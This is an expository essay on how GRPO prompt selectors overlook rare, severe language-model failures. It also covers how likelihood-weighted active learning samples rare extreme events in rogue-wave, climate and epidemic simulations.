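Once developers have a reward model, or an automatic checker for answers that are plainly right or wrong, they can train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each prompt many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Since the model supplies the answers, the main choice about data is which prompts it attempts. Many selection methods published in 2026 favour prompts that the model gets right about half the time, because a widely used training algorithm learns only from prompts with both good and bad attempts. These methods give a score close to zero to a prompt on which the model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts. The algorithm would learn little about such a rare failure even if prompts were chosen at random, and it may learn almost nothing if the selection method skips prompts before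 the model attempts them.

### Learning from differences within a group

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For each prompt, the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, or attempts, often eight. If rollout $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight answers are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), each right answer gets an advantage of 0.54 and each wrong one −1.62. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This holds whether all eight answers were right or all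 eight were wrong.

Suppose the model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, independently each time. All $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$U(p) = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G .$$

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the chance of a mixed group peaks at a success rate of $p=0.5$ and falls equally on both sides. With eight rollouts, the chance is 99.2% at the peak, 33.7% at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and 7.7% at 99%. The paper also shows that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to $G-1$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero, however the rewards split. By this measure, every mixed group carries the same amount of signal, so the method ranks prompts by their predicted chance of producing one.

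This goal differs from expected information gain, which would be zero for a prompt known to succeed exactly half the time. Such a prompt gets the top score here because GRPO is used to change the success rate, not to estimate it. If two prompts have the same estimated success rate, *ThinkPrior*'s score is higher for the one with more evidence behind the estimate. The score does not include any value for checking whether a prompt that seems safe really is.

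### Why developers drop uniform groups

Generating rollouts uses more compute than any other part of this kind of training, and many rollouts give no learning signal. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, report that uniform groups make up about half of a randomly chosen batch. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), a study of models that learn to call software tools, only around 20% of prompts gave a learning signal.

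DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In tests by Okonkwo and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this filter raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.8% to 36.5%, but it took almost three times as many rollouts. Their method predicts each prompt's success rate from earlier visits and avoids most uniform groups in advance. It reached 37.6% with 1.25 times the rollouts of plain GRPO.

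For mathematics, choosing prompts with mixed outcomes is a sensible way to save compute. A model that solves a problem 9,999 times in 10,000 has little left to learn from it, and under GRPO a group of attempts with identical rewards provides no learning signal from reward. Such groups may even do harm, because many training runs include a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, and both act on every prompt regardless of reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that these terms dominate the update when a group's rewards barely differ, and they argue that this pushes the model towards generic reasoning that ignores the question. Keeping only the prompts with the most varied rewards improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

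Choosing prompts for mixed outcomes does not always help. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO beat GRPO with the filter in a small-scale test. In *Prompt replay* (2026), a method that reuses prompts with success rates near 0.5 learned faster than the baseline at first, but the two later converged. On a safety-classification task in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), DAPO's filter rejected whole batches so often that the run used up its rollout allowance and stopped early, though the resulting classifier was still competitive.

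### One failure in 10,000 attempts

The argument from economy assumes that a nearly perfect success rate is good enough. Suppose instead that a model gives a safe answer to a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000 and a dangerous one otherwise. With $G=8$,

$$U(0.9999) = 1-0.9999^8-0.0001^8 \approx 0.0008 .$$

A mixed group appears in about 0.08% of visits, or once in 1,250, and a filter that drops uniform groups discards the prompt on all other visits. A training run that goes through the data eight times makes 64 attempts at the prompt and has a 0.6% chance of producing the failure even once.

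If the failure does appear, GRPO reacts strongly to it, but the reaction does not depend on the harm. Give the seven safe answers a reward of 1 and the dangerous one a reward of $1-h$, where $h$ stands for the severity. The group's mean is $1-h/8$, so the dangerous answer lies $7h/8$ below it. The standard deviation is $h/\sqrt8$, and the advantage is

$$A = -\frac{7h/8}{h/\sqrt8} = -\frac{7}{\sqrt8} \approx -2.5 .$$

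GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels out severity. If the other seven answers are fine, a rude remark and instructions for a nerve agent both get an advantage of −2.47 with the sample standard deviation, as in *ThinkPrior*, or −2.65 with the population version. Some variants of GRPO leave out this division. The advantage is then $-7h/8$, where $h$ is how far the bad answer's reward falls below the others', so it grows with severity only if the reward accounts for severity.

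Severe failures can also hide on prompts that the selector likes. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied a similar problem with rare correct solutions. They worked out the chance that a group is mixed but contains no example of some rare kind of correct answer. The formula works equally well for failures. If a prompt fails with probability $f$ in total and in a severe way with probability $t$, the chance of a mixed group without a severe failure is

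$$(1-t)^G-(f-t)^G-(1-f)^G .$$

A prompt might get a mildly bad answer 10% of the time and a severely bad one 0.01% of the time. About 57% of its groups are mixed, so it scores highly, but only about one mixed group in 700 contains a severe failure. Training on the other mixed groups may also reduce severe failures if the two kinds of failure are similar, but the selection score does not account for this.

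The remedy in *F-GRPO* for rare successes would worsen the neglect of rare failures. It multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\text{share correct})^\gamma$, so training puts less weight on prompts the model already does well on. With groups of eight attempts per problem, this raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 256 tries from 64.1% to 70.3%. But when one attempt in eight fails, the share correct is 0.875, so at $\gamma=1$ the group's advantages shrink by a factor of eight and the failed attempt's advantage goes from −2.5 to −0.31.

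### What the selector adds to the neglect

Dropping a uniform group after sampling it affects rare failures differently from skipping the prompt beforehand. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that dropping uniform groups after sampling only rescales the expected update from the rewards. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, and the filter never discards the group in which the failure appeared. Choosing prompts before sampling, however, changes the training objective.

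The difference is large in a simple example with a pool of 10,000 prompts. The model fails 50% of the time on half of the prompts and once in 10,000 attempts on the other half. The budget is 10,000 visits of eight rollouts each, and the failure rates stay fixed.

| How prompts are chosen | Visits to rare-failure prompts | Rare failures sampled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,000 | 4 |
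| At random, dropping uniform groups afterwards | 5,000 | 4 |
| In proportion to the chance of a mixed group | 8 | 0.006 |
| The same, but a quarter of visits at random | 1,256 | 1 |
| Highest chance of a mixed group first | 0 | 0 |

Random selection gets four useful groups from 40,000 rollouts on the rare-failure prompts, a low yield caused by the algorithm and the rarity of the failures (first row). The selector reduces that yield by a further factor of about 600 (third row). Reserving a quarter of the visits for random prompts recovers a quarter of the useful groups that random selection finds.

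One drawback of the after-the-fact filter isn't in the table. If a run penalises drift from the starting model, that penalty helps keep the model's behaviour on each prompt from changing. Dropping an all-safe group removes the penalty on that group's prompt.

A similar imbalance arises between tasks. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained models on several kinds of puzzle at once and found that tasks with many uniform groups had less influence on training than intended. In plain GRPO, this happens because uniform groups take up places in the batch without affecting the update. Dropping them doesn't fix the imbalance, because the filtered batch then has too few prompts from those tasks. The paper's sampler keeps drawing prompts from each task until it fills that task's quota of mixed groups. Together with extra weight for the weakest tasks, this raised accuracy on the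 worst of three tasks by at least six percentage points over DAPO. If a model fails at a task once in 10,000 attempts, however, each mixed group would take about 10,000 rollouts to find, and the sampler stops at a fixed limit even if the quota isn't filled.

### How recent selectors treat nearly perfect prompts

*ThinkPrior* scores prompts before training starts. A smaller model attempts each one 16 times, and its results give a first estimate of the main model's success rate, weighted as about four observations. At each training step, the method picks the eight prompts it estimates are most likely to produce a mixed group, then updates its estimates with the main model's results. On 250 mathematics problems, 13.8% of the groups in the first ten steps were uniform, compared with 37.9% for random selection. The smaller model's estimates made little difference to final accuracy. Adding the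 method to DAPO cut the number of rollouts by 10.6% with no change in accuracy on the main benchmark.

Under *ThinkPrior*'s formula, a prompt that the smaller model solved 8 times out of 16 starts with a score of 0.89, and one it solved all 16 times starts with 0.0012. The second prompt is not selected until nearly every other score has fallen below its own. Only selected prompts get new observations, so if the main model fails on this one, the estimate stays wrong, as it did with uncertainty sampling on hate speech.

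In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups later in training. They briefly train a copy of the model on 512 prompts and measure the success rate on every prompt in the pool before and after, with four rollouts each time. Each prompt's score is the chance of a mixed group at the later success rate, multiplied by the drop in the chance of an all-wrong group. A prompt that goes from 5% to 20% scores 0.412, while one that goes from 55% to 92% scores 0.001. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, selecting prompts by this score gave 60.7% mixed groups and 39.5% accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 37.7% for random selection. The measurements used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

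The method gives a prompt a score of zero if its success rate falls during the trial training. Ellison and colleagues reason that a fall is as likely to be forgetting as a useful return to mixed results. For safety, though, developers would want to look at a prompt on which training has started to cause failures. The method keeps some protection against neglecting these prompts because it draws a quarter of its prompts uniformly at random, as in the fourth row of the table.

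Another method keeps some uniform groups. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts with large gradients that don't duplicate one another, measured on the internal features of a small model. A uniform group has no gradient from its rewards, so this rule would leave out every problem that the small model always gets wrong. The method adds all of those problems back because the main model should eventually learn to solve them. Combined with a new ordering of the data, the selection raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 49.5% to 52.6%, using about 43% of the pool. But it still leaves out the prompts that the small model always gets right, where a rare failure would go unnoticed.

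Some training recipes remove prompts permanently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) drops any prompt whose past success rate reaches 90%, and *ReNCE* (2026) drops those above 80%. If the model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, either rule would almost certainly remove that prompt after its first group of attempts. With groups of eight, the 80% rule would remove it even if one of those attempts failed, since seven right answers out of eight is 87.5%.

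### Solved prompts that start to fail again

Permanently removing solved prompts also works only if the model keeps solving them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, reviewed prompts on which every rollout had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Training on other prompts changes the same network, so it can make the model worse at a prompt that no longer contributes any training signal.

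Luck could explain part of the 21%. Even if a model fails a prompt at a constant rate of 3%, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 22% of the time. There is better evidence of real forgetting from an experiment in which the model reviewed the same prompts either immediately or after a delay. Performance with delayed review fell further behind as the delay increased, up to 40 steps.

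Qin and colleagues then set aside about 2% of the training prompts for reviews. Average accuracy on eight image-reasoning benchmarks was 3.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 3.4 higher than with DAPO, with no increase in rollouts per step. Such reviews take little compute and help guard against a failure that becomes common. If the failure rate on a prompt rises from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a single review of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of catching the failure. If the rate rises only to one in 1,000, the chance is 0.8%.

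### Safety training without a selector

Most of the selection results above come from reasoning tasks, and none measures rare, severe failures. One study of safety training comes closer, though it used no prompt selector. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Another language model graded the answers. VibeThinker-3B showed no learning when trained with GRPO on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

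Latif and colleagues attribute this to uniform groups, in which all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward. During training, the model also received instructions to refuse harmful requests, so it could easily produce eight clean refusals. The run returned to each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, and any prompt whose responses had become uniform would have stopped contributing to training. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not report the share of uniform groups.

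In their exploratory runs, the rate of unsafe answers was 15.4% before training, 21.3% after training on 30 prompts, 19.5% with 100 and 15.2% with 1,000. The runs may have differed in other settings too. Even the largest training set lowered the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error, so a shortage of prompts can't fully explain the lack of improvement. The model might, for example, have learned to behave well only when given the safety instructions, which the test left out.

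A different algorithm did learn from the 30 prompts. It makes small random changes to the model's weights, compares the average rewards of 30 altered copies, and moves towards the better ones while staying close to the starting model. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but this method compares whole models, so it can use differences that GRPO misses. Unsafe answers fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. The comparison isn't even, because the method used 90,000 rollouts and GRPO used 19,200. Still, the result suggests that the prompts contained something to learn and that the algorithm was at least part of the problem.

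In safety training, a group can also be uniform because every answer in it is unsafe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained several reasoning models on harmful requests and found that half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. On the hardest prompts, unsafe answers stayed common and became more varied as training went on. To provide a signal even when all eight answers are unsafe, they also give the model a safe example to imitate. With this and other changes, a 4-billion-parameter model had an average error rate of 1.7% on four safety benchmarks, compared with 24.9% under plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues treat an all-safe group as a sign that the model has nothing more to learn from that prompt, which is true of most such prompts but not of one that produces an unsafe answer once in 10,000 attempts.

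*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to log the share of uniform groups from the first step. In safety training, logging all-safe and all-unsafe groups separately would help, because they need different remedies. An example answer can help when every attempt at a prompt is unsafe. When all eight attempts are safe, the developer needs many more attempts, or a way to elicit bad outputs deliberately, to tell whether a rare failure remains.

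## Rogue waves and extreme weather: weighting uncertainty by the rarity of the outcome

None of the selection scores described so far depends on the size of the harm. Engineers who study waves, ships and storms have partly fixed this. Their models predict a number, such as the height of the largest wave that will hit an oil platform, and that number indicates how bad the outcome is. To choose training examples, they weight the model's uncertainty about an input by the rarity of the outcome the model predicts for it. In most of the published simulations, models trained on these examples reproduce the tail of the outcome distribution better than models trained on the same number of other examples. But the weight measures rarity rather than harm, and the method can overlook a disaster if the conditions that lead to it are improbable enough.

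### What squared error leaves out

A rogue wave is a rare, giant wave that endangers ships and offshore structures. According to *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators* (Pickering, Guth and colleagues, 2022), the largest on record was 25.6 metres high and hit the Draupner oil platform in the North Sea on 1 January 1995. Engineers can simulate how a given sea state develops, but in many such problems a single run takes days or even weeks (Blanchard and Sapsis, 2020, *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*). So they run a limited number of simulations and train a faster model, called a surrogate, to predict the rest. They have to choose which inputs to simulate, and they usually know, or assume, how often each input occurs.

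When the outcome is a number, uncertainty sampling picks the input with the largest predictive variance $\sigma^2(x)$. One way to estimate this variance is from the disagreement among separately trained networks, as with the vehicle detectors. With two networks, the estimate is half the squared difference between their predictions, so predictions of 4 and 6 metres give a variance of 2.

Uncertainty sampling is sensible if the goal is a low mean squared error. If the variance is estimated well, it equals the expected squared error at that input, so reducing the variance reduces the error. But a model with a low mean squared error can still be useless for predicting extreme waves. Suppose that a surrogate is 10 centimetres off on ordinary seas, and that for one sea state in 100,000 it predicts 5 metres when the true height is 20. The rogue waves add 0.00225 square metres to the mean squared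 error, while the 10-centimetre errors add 0.01. Uncertainty sampling could therefore choose all its training examples to reduce the 10-centimetre errors.

The variance can also be blind to what earlier simulations found. Many surrogates are Gaussian processes, which predict by interpolating between known points and have the variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs already simulated, $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and $K$ holds the similarities among the simulated inputs, plus any noise. The outputs do not appear in the formula, so with the settings of $k$ held fixed, a simulation that produced a 25-metre wave leaves the same variances as one that produced a ripple. Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, showed that in a linear model with known noise, ignoring the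 outputs in this way leads to sampling along uncertain directions even if they have no effect on the output. A common approximation to the mutual information between inputs and outputs behaves in nearly the same way.

Blanchard and Sapsis plotted the points each method chose for a simulated oscillator with two input parameters, driven by random forces. Large responses came only from improbable inputs. Uncertainty sampling spread its points evenly over the whole input space, with many on the boundary. A related method that weights the variance by how often each input occurs had the opposite problem, since it sampled only the centre, where inputs are common, and missed the regions that produced the large responses.

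### Dividing by the output density

The likelihood-weighted criterion that Blanchard and Sapsis introduced multiplies the variance by a ratio of two probability densities:

$$q(x) = \sigma^2(x)\,\frac{p_x(x)}{p_y(\hat y(x))} .$$

The score increases with the surrogate's predictive variance $\sigma^2(x)$ and with the input density $p_x(x)$, which is higher for inputs that occur often. In the denominator, $p_y$ is the density of the surrogate's prediction $\hat y(x)$ among all the outcomes it predicts. If the surrogate predicts a wave height that hardly any other sea state produces, the denominator is tiny and the score is large.

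To calculate $p_y$, the engineers run the surrogate on a very large number of inputs, which takes little compute, and smooth the histogram of its outputs. They repeat this after each round of simulations, so the weights change as the surrogate learns.

Sapsis illustrates the ratio with the function $y = 0.1x_1 - 0.5x_2$, where both inputs follow a standard bell curve. The second input affects $y$ five times as strongly as the first. The table gives the ratio at the centre and at two points four standard deviations away.

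| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Input density | Output | Output density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.159 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.203 |
| (4, 0) | 0.0000534 | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.0000928 |
| (0, 4) | 0.0000534 | −2 | 0.000357 | 0.150 |

The two outer points are equally improbable, each with about a three-thousandth of the density at the centre. The first produces an unremarkable output, so its ratio is negligible. The second produces an extreme output, which offsets most of its improbability, so its ratio is only about a quarter lower than at the centre.

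The ratio has a simple meaning. The density of an output adds up contributions from all the inputs that lead to it, so $p_x(x)/p_y(\hat y(x))$ measures how much of that output's density comes from the neighbourhood of $x$. Over all the inputs that lead to one output, these contributions add up to 1. Sapsis's derivation uses the same fact in the form

$$\int \sigma^2(x)\,\frac{p_x(x)}{p_y(\hat y(x))}\,dx = \int \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(x)\,\big|\,\hat y(x)=s\big]\,ds .$$

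The right-hand side takes the average variance among inputs with predicted output $s$ and adds it up over all values of $s$ with equal weight. The range from 20 to 21 metres therefore counts as much as the range from 2 to 3 metres, even if waves in the higher range come once a century and waves in the lower range come every day.

### From the error in the logarithm to the ratio

The ratio was not an arbitrary choice. It comes from a particular way of measuring how well a surrogate reproduces the distribution of outcomes, the log-density error:

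$$\int \big|\log p_{\text{true}}(s) - \log p_y(s)\big|\,ds .$$

The integral runs over a finite range of outputs. If the surrogate's density at an output is half the true density, the error there is $\log 2$, or 0.693, however rare the output is. The more familiar Kullback-Leibler divergence would multiply this error by the true density, so the contribution would be 0.277 at an ordinary output with a density of 0.4, and 0.0000007 in the tail, at a density of 0.000001.

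Nobody can compute the log-density error during sampling, because the true distribution is unknown. Sapsis and Blanchard (2021), in *Optimal criteria and their asymptotic form for data selection*, therefore asked how large it could be. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the surrogate's error at input $x$. Such errors move outcomes from one value to another, and if they are small they change the density at $s$ by about

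$$\left|\frac{d}{ds}\int_{\hat y(x)=s} p_x(x)\,\Delta(x)\,dx\right| .$$

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity equals the change in the quantity divided by the quantity, so the log-density error at $s$ is this expression divided by the output density $p_y(s)$. Sapsis points out that with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra factor of the density would cancel this denominator.

The theory of Gaussian processes then supplies a limit on $\Delta(x)$. Among all functions of a fixed size, in a technical sense that includes smoothness, the largest possible error at $x$ is $\sigma(x)$. Putting that in and adding up over all outputs gives the worst case on the left below. A standard inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, gives the simpler bound on the right:

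$$\int \frac{p_x(x)\,|p_y'(\hat y(x))|}{p_y(\hat y(x))^2}\,\sigma(x)\,dx \;\le\; c\left[\int \frac{p_x(x)}{p_y(\hat y(x))}\,\sigma^2(x)\,dx\right]^{1/2} .$$

The constant $c$ does not depend on which input comes next, so the best next input is the one that most reduces the integral on the right. Finding it exactly requires calculating how each candidate would change the variance everywhere, which for neural networks means retraining for each candidate. The criterion $q(x)$ is a shortcut that selects the input where the integrand is currently largest.

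Gong and Pan (2023), in *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification*, point out that Cauchy-Schwarz can split the left-hand side in many ways, and that other splits would put other powers on the two densities. So the derivation supports dividing by some power of the output density, but not the plain ratio in particular. They also give an example in which the ratio does badly. For any increasing function of one input, the output density is the input density divided by the slope, so the ratio equals the slope. The S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ has a slope of 0.25 at $x=0$ and 0.018 at $x=4$. The criterion therefore gives the middle of the curve 14 times the weight of the high outputs near $x=4$, regardless of how probable the inputs or outputs are.

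Their other objection, which matters more for neglect, is that the derivation assumes the surrogate is already close to the truth, while people choose samples because it isn't. If the surrogate predicts ordinary outcomes for a region that actually produces rogue waves, the output density there is high, so the region gets a low weight and may never be explored. The same problem arises when a hate-speech classifier is confident about an unfamiliar comment.

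Gong and Pan's version raises the output density to an adjustable power. It also adds two more copies of the weight, one calculated after shifting every prediction up by a multiple of its standard deviation and the other after shifting it down. If the surrogate has missed a peak but is unsure about the region, one of the shifted predictions will look extreme, and the method will sample there. Gong and Pan report lower errors than with the original criterion on several problems, including two that earlier papers had used to demonstrate that criterion. The best settings vary with the problem, and they could find them only by trial and error. The method also needs a large variance in the missed region. If two networks make the same wrong prediction there, the variance is zero and so is the score, whatever the weight.

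### Rogue waves in up to 20 dimensions

The best-known tests use a simplified equation for waves in one dimension, which Majda, McLaughlin and Tabak proposed in 1997. Under suitable conditions, a harmless-looking wave pattern focuses its energy and grows into a single wave more than three times as high. The input is the starting pattern, described by a handful of random coefficients, and the output is the greatest wave height at a fixed later time.

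Pickering and colleagues trained small groups of neural networks on versions of this problem with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 coefficients. They compared the weighted criterion with uncertainty sampling and with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each coefficient into equal slices and spreads the samples over all of them. With 2 to 6 coefficients, weighted sampling reduced the log-density error fastest. With 8, choosing up to 25 inputs at a time worked as well as choosing one, so engineers can run the simulations in parallel. Groups of two networks gave lower errors than larger groups, but their results varied more from run to run.

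The gap was widest with 20 coefficients, where the researchers added 50 inputs at a time, up to about 5,000. As data accumulated, the error fell under weighted sampling but rose under the other two methods. Pickering and colleagues connect this rise with double descent, an effect in which extra data temporarily makes a model worse. They think evenly spread samples force the network to fit complicated behaviour that does not affect the distribution of wave heights.

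They also tried initial training sets with and without extreme waves, and the final errors were similar. In both cases the method settled on starting patterns within about two standard deviations of normal. These patterns are close to the point at which a wave becomes unstable, but they are neither common nor extreme, so a search for dangerous seas that picked the highest starting waves would have missed them.

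Three features of the 20-coefficient test limit what it shows. A fully reliable reference distribution would have needed more than 10 million simulations, so Pickering and colleagues used 100,000 and checked how well the surrogate reproduced the outcomes on those same inputs. The reference inputs came from Latin hypercube sampling and may have missed parts of the real tail. The test also measured performance by log-density error, which the criterion had been derived to reduce. The comparison is good evidence that the approximations in the derivation work on this problem, but it can't show that log-density error is the right measure for a ship's captain. That error compares only the distributions of outcomes, so a surrogate that predicted the right number of rogue waves from the wrong starting patterns could still get a perfect score.

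The same team applied the method to the bending stress on a ship's hull, using 3,000 computationally demanding simulations run in advance, and again it learned the distribution faster than Latin hypercube sampling. But in earlier tests, Blanchard and Sapsis found that weighted and plain uncertainty sampling did about equally well on a standard model of water flowing through a borehole, even though the model's outcomes have a heavy tail. They suspect this was because six of the eight inputs were uniformly distributed. They expect the method to help when the events of interest are rare and extreme enough, and say it may give no advantage otherwise. Pickering and colleagues also caution that their results are empirical and come with no guarantees.

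### Choosing from a fixed archive

In those tests the researchers could simulate almost any input. In a weather archive the outcomes are already known, so the task is active sampling. Champenois and Sapsis's 2025 paper *What are the most informative data points for predicting extreme events?* adapted the criterion to this setting. Each round adds the ten highest-scoring examples to the training set.

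The first test used the wave equation, with eight coefficients and a pool of about 100,000 examples. After 150 rounds, each method had chosen about 1,500 examples. Weighted selection gave a clearly lower log-density error than uncertainty sampling or random choice. Uncertainty sampling had the lower mean squared error at first, but weighted selection eventually reached a similar level.

The methods did not choose from the same examples, so the comparison with random selection needs care. Random selection drew from a pool in which inputs occurred at their natural frequencies. The other two methods drew from a pool made by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the extremes far more thoroughly. Champenois and Sapsis chose this arrangement to make random selection a tougher competitor, since it did worse when it drew from the evenly spread pool. But real archives resemble the natural pool, in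 which most of the extreme inputs would be missing, and the test does not show how well weighted selection works there. The comparison between weighted selection and uncertainty sampling is more direct because both drew from the same pool.

The second test used a real archive. Global climate simulations on a coarse grid get many local details wrong, and Champenois and Sapsis trained a network to correct these errors. They trained it on ten years of data at eight snapshots a day, or 29,200 examples. Each example paired a coarse snapshot of temperature, humidity and wind with the best available reconstruction of the actual weather. Each coarse snapshot has about 100,000 numbers, too many to estimate a density directly, so they compressed it to a few main patterns before calculating $p_x$.

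They selected up to 750 snapshots, or 2.6% of the archive, for each of three outcomes: the dominant pattern of global temperature, the temperature in Paris and the humidity in Ankara.

| Outcome | Log-density error, compared with random selection | Mean squared error, compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature pattern | Lower | Similar |
| Temperature in Paris | Lower | Similar |
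| Humidity in Ankara | Lower (wet side only) | Higher |

For Paris, 310 snapshots were enough to match both tails of the distribution better than random selection did. Champenois and Sapsis did not expect to improve the mean squared error, since the criterion isn't designed to reduce it. Still, the humidity result shows that matching the tail better can make predictions worse on ordinary days.

The selected snapshots suggest a reason for the higher error. Champenois and Sapsis sorted the archive into six typical weather patterns and checked which ones the method favoured. For Paris, the rarest pattern made up 13% of the archive but 37% of the first 310 snapshots selected. It resembles a heat dome, a mass of hot air that stays in place for days, so the method found a physically meaningful kind of extreme without anyone specifying it in advance. For Ankara, a pattern that made up 14% of the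 archive accounted for 96% of the selection, about 299 snapshots. A network trained on only about a dozen snapshots of all other weather could easily do worse on an average day, but the researchers do not test whether this caused the higher error.

The climate test compared weighted selection only with random selection, so plain uncertainty sampling might have done as well, with some or all of the improvement coming from the variance term. The "true" distribution was the output of the same network trained on all 29,200 snapshots, not a record of real weather. A low error therefore means that training on 750 well-chosen snapshots gives nearly the same distribution as training on the whole archive. If the network misjudges heatwaves even with all the data, it will also misjudge them when trained on the smaller set.

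### Rarity as a stand-in for harm

With the wave equation, rarity and severity go together, because the higher a wave is above the ordinary range, the less often it occurs. Pickering and colleagues state that the method assumes this. If extreme outcomes are not rare, they do not lie in the tail, and dividing by the output density directs samples elsewhere. For example, if half of all winter storms send water over a sea wall, flooding has a high density and the criterion gives it no extra weight.

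Weighting by rarity can also give a large weight to a harmless outcome, such as a winter in which the sea stays almost flat. In the Ankara test, Champenois and Sapsis measured the log-density error only on the wet side, where floods are, but the selection score they describe would be as high for an improbably dry prediction as for an improbably wet one.

Because the criterion treats equal ranges of the output equally, its scores depend heavily on which output the engineers choose. Suppose they predict the square of the wave height, which is proportional to the wave's energy, instead of the height $y$. If the variance is small, the variance of the new output is $4y^2$ times the old one, and its density is the old density divided by $2y$. Each score is therefore multiplied by $8y^3$, a factor eight times as large for a 20-metre wave as for a 10-metre wave, even though the sea and the surrogate's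 knowledge of it are unchanged. Engineers who choose an output for this criterion are therefore also deciding how much more the worst outcomes count, whether or not they think of it as a judgement about harm.

### The epidemic that the method left unexplored

Pickering and colleagues' pandemic example shows a different gap. They simulated a disease in a population of 100 million people, 50 of them infected at the start, and predicted the number infected after 45 days. Two parameters described how the infection rate varied randomly over time. The method began with three simulations and added more one at a time.

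After about 50 rounds, the surrogate reproduced the distribution of infections almost exactly. It had mapped two dangerous regions of the parameters, one with probable, large outbreaks and one with catastrophic outbreaks. But the method left out a third region that also produced very many infections, because those parameter values were improbable. Pickering and colleagues present this as a strength because the region contributes almost nothing to the distribution of outcomes and omitting it saves simulations.

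Because of this ratio, the criterion neglects improbable inputs that lead to a disaster when more likely inputs lead to one of the same size. Suppose two regions both lead to ten million infections, but inputs in the first are 10,000 times as likely as inputs in the second. Nearly all of the output density at ten million then comes from the first region, so the weight in the second is 10,000 times smaller. The method will not simulate anything in the second region until the surrogate's standard deviation in the first has fallen to a hundredth of its value in the second. If the second region instead led to a number of infections that no other region produces, the output density at that number would also be tiny, which would raise the weight.

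By the standard of expected harm, this is the right order of priorities, because the two regions do the same damage and one is 10,000 times as probable. But the calculation depends on the input density being accurate, and the random infection rates in this example were an assumption of the model. Epidemiologists seldom know the probability of an unusual infection curve to within a factor of ten. The log-density error would not reveal a mistake in the input density, because the "true" distribution is calculated using the same density.

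The neglect also matters for preventing outbreaks, not only for counting them. If a public-health plan blocks the likely route, the unlikely one becomes the main remaining danger, and the surrogate has never been trained on it.

### Learning when the data contain no extremes

All of these methods rely on the surrogate giving some indication of where the extremes are. Chang and Sapsis argue in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (first posted in October 2025) that active learning works poorly if the starting data contain no extreme events, because the method then explores more or less at random until it finds one. This fits Gong and Pan's objection but is in tension with the 20-coefficient wave test, in which starting sets without extremes did no harm. In that test the method could request any simulation, and the surrogate evidently learned enough from moderate waves to indicate where larger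 ones might form. Neither condition is guaranteed in other problems, and a method working from a fixed archive cannot request new simulations.

Chang and Sapsis first prove that ordinary training must fail in such a case. If extremes have a probability of one in a thousand, a random sample of 51 examples or fewer has at least a 95% chance of including none. The theorem covers models whose net error in the ordinary region is at most a fraction $C<1$ of their net error in the extreme region, which is what we would expect of a model that has seen only ordinary examples. The distribution of such a model's predictions then differs from the true one by at least

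$$(1-C)\,\left|\int_{\text{extremes}} \big(y(x)-\hat y(x)\big)\,p_x(x)\,dx\right| .$$

The difference here is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model underestimates one-in-a-thousand waves by 15 metres and $C$ is 0.2, the distance is at least 1.2 centimetres. It is small because it averages over all waves, but fitting the same ordinary data more carefully will not remove it.

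The proposed solution is to tell the model what the distribution of outcomes should look like. Training minimises the usual error on the examples plus a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat y(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda\,W_1\big(\text{distribution of }\hat y,\ \nu_0\big) ,$$

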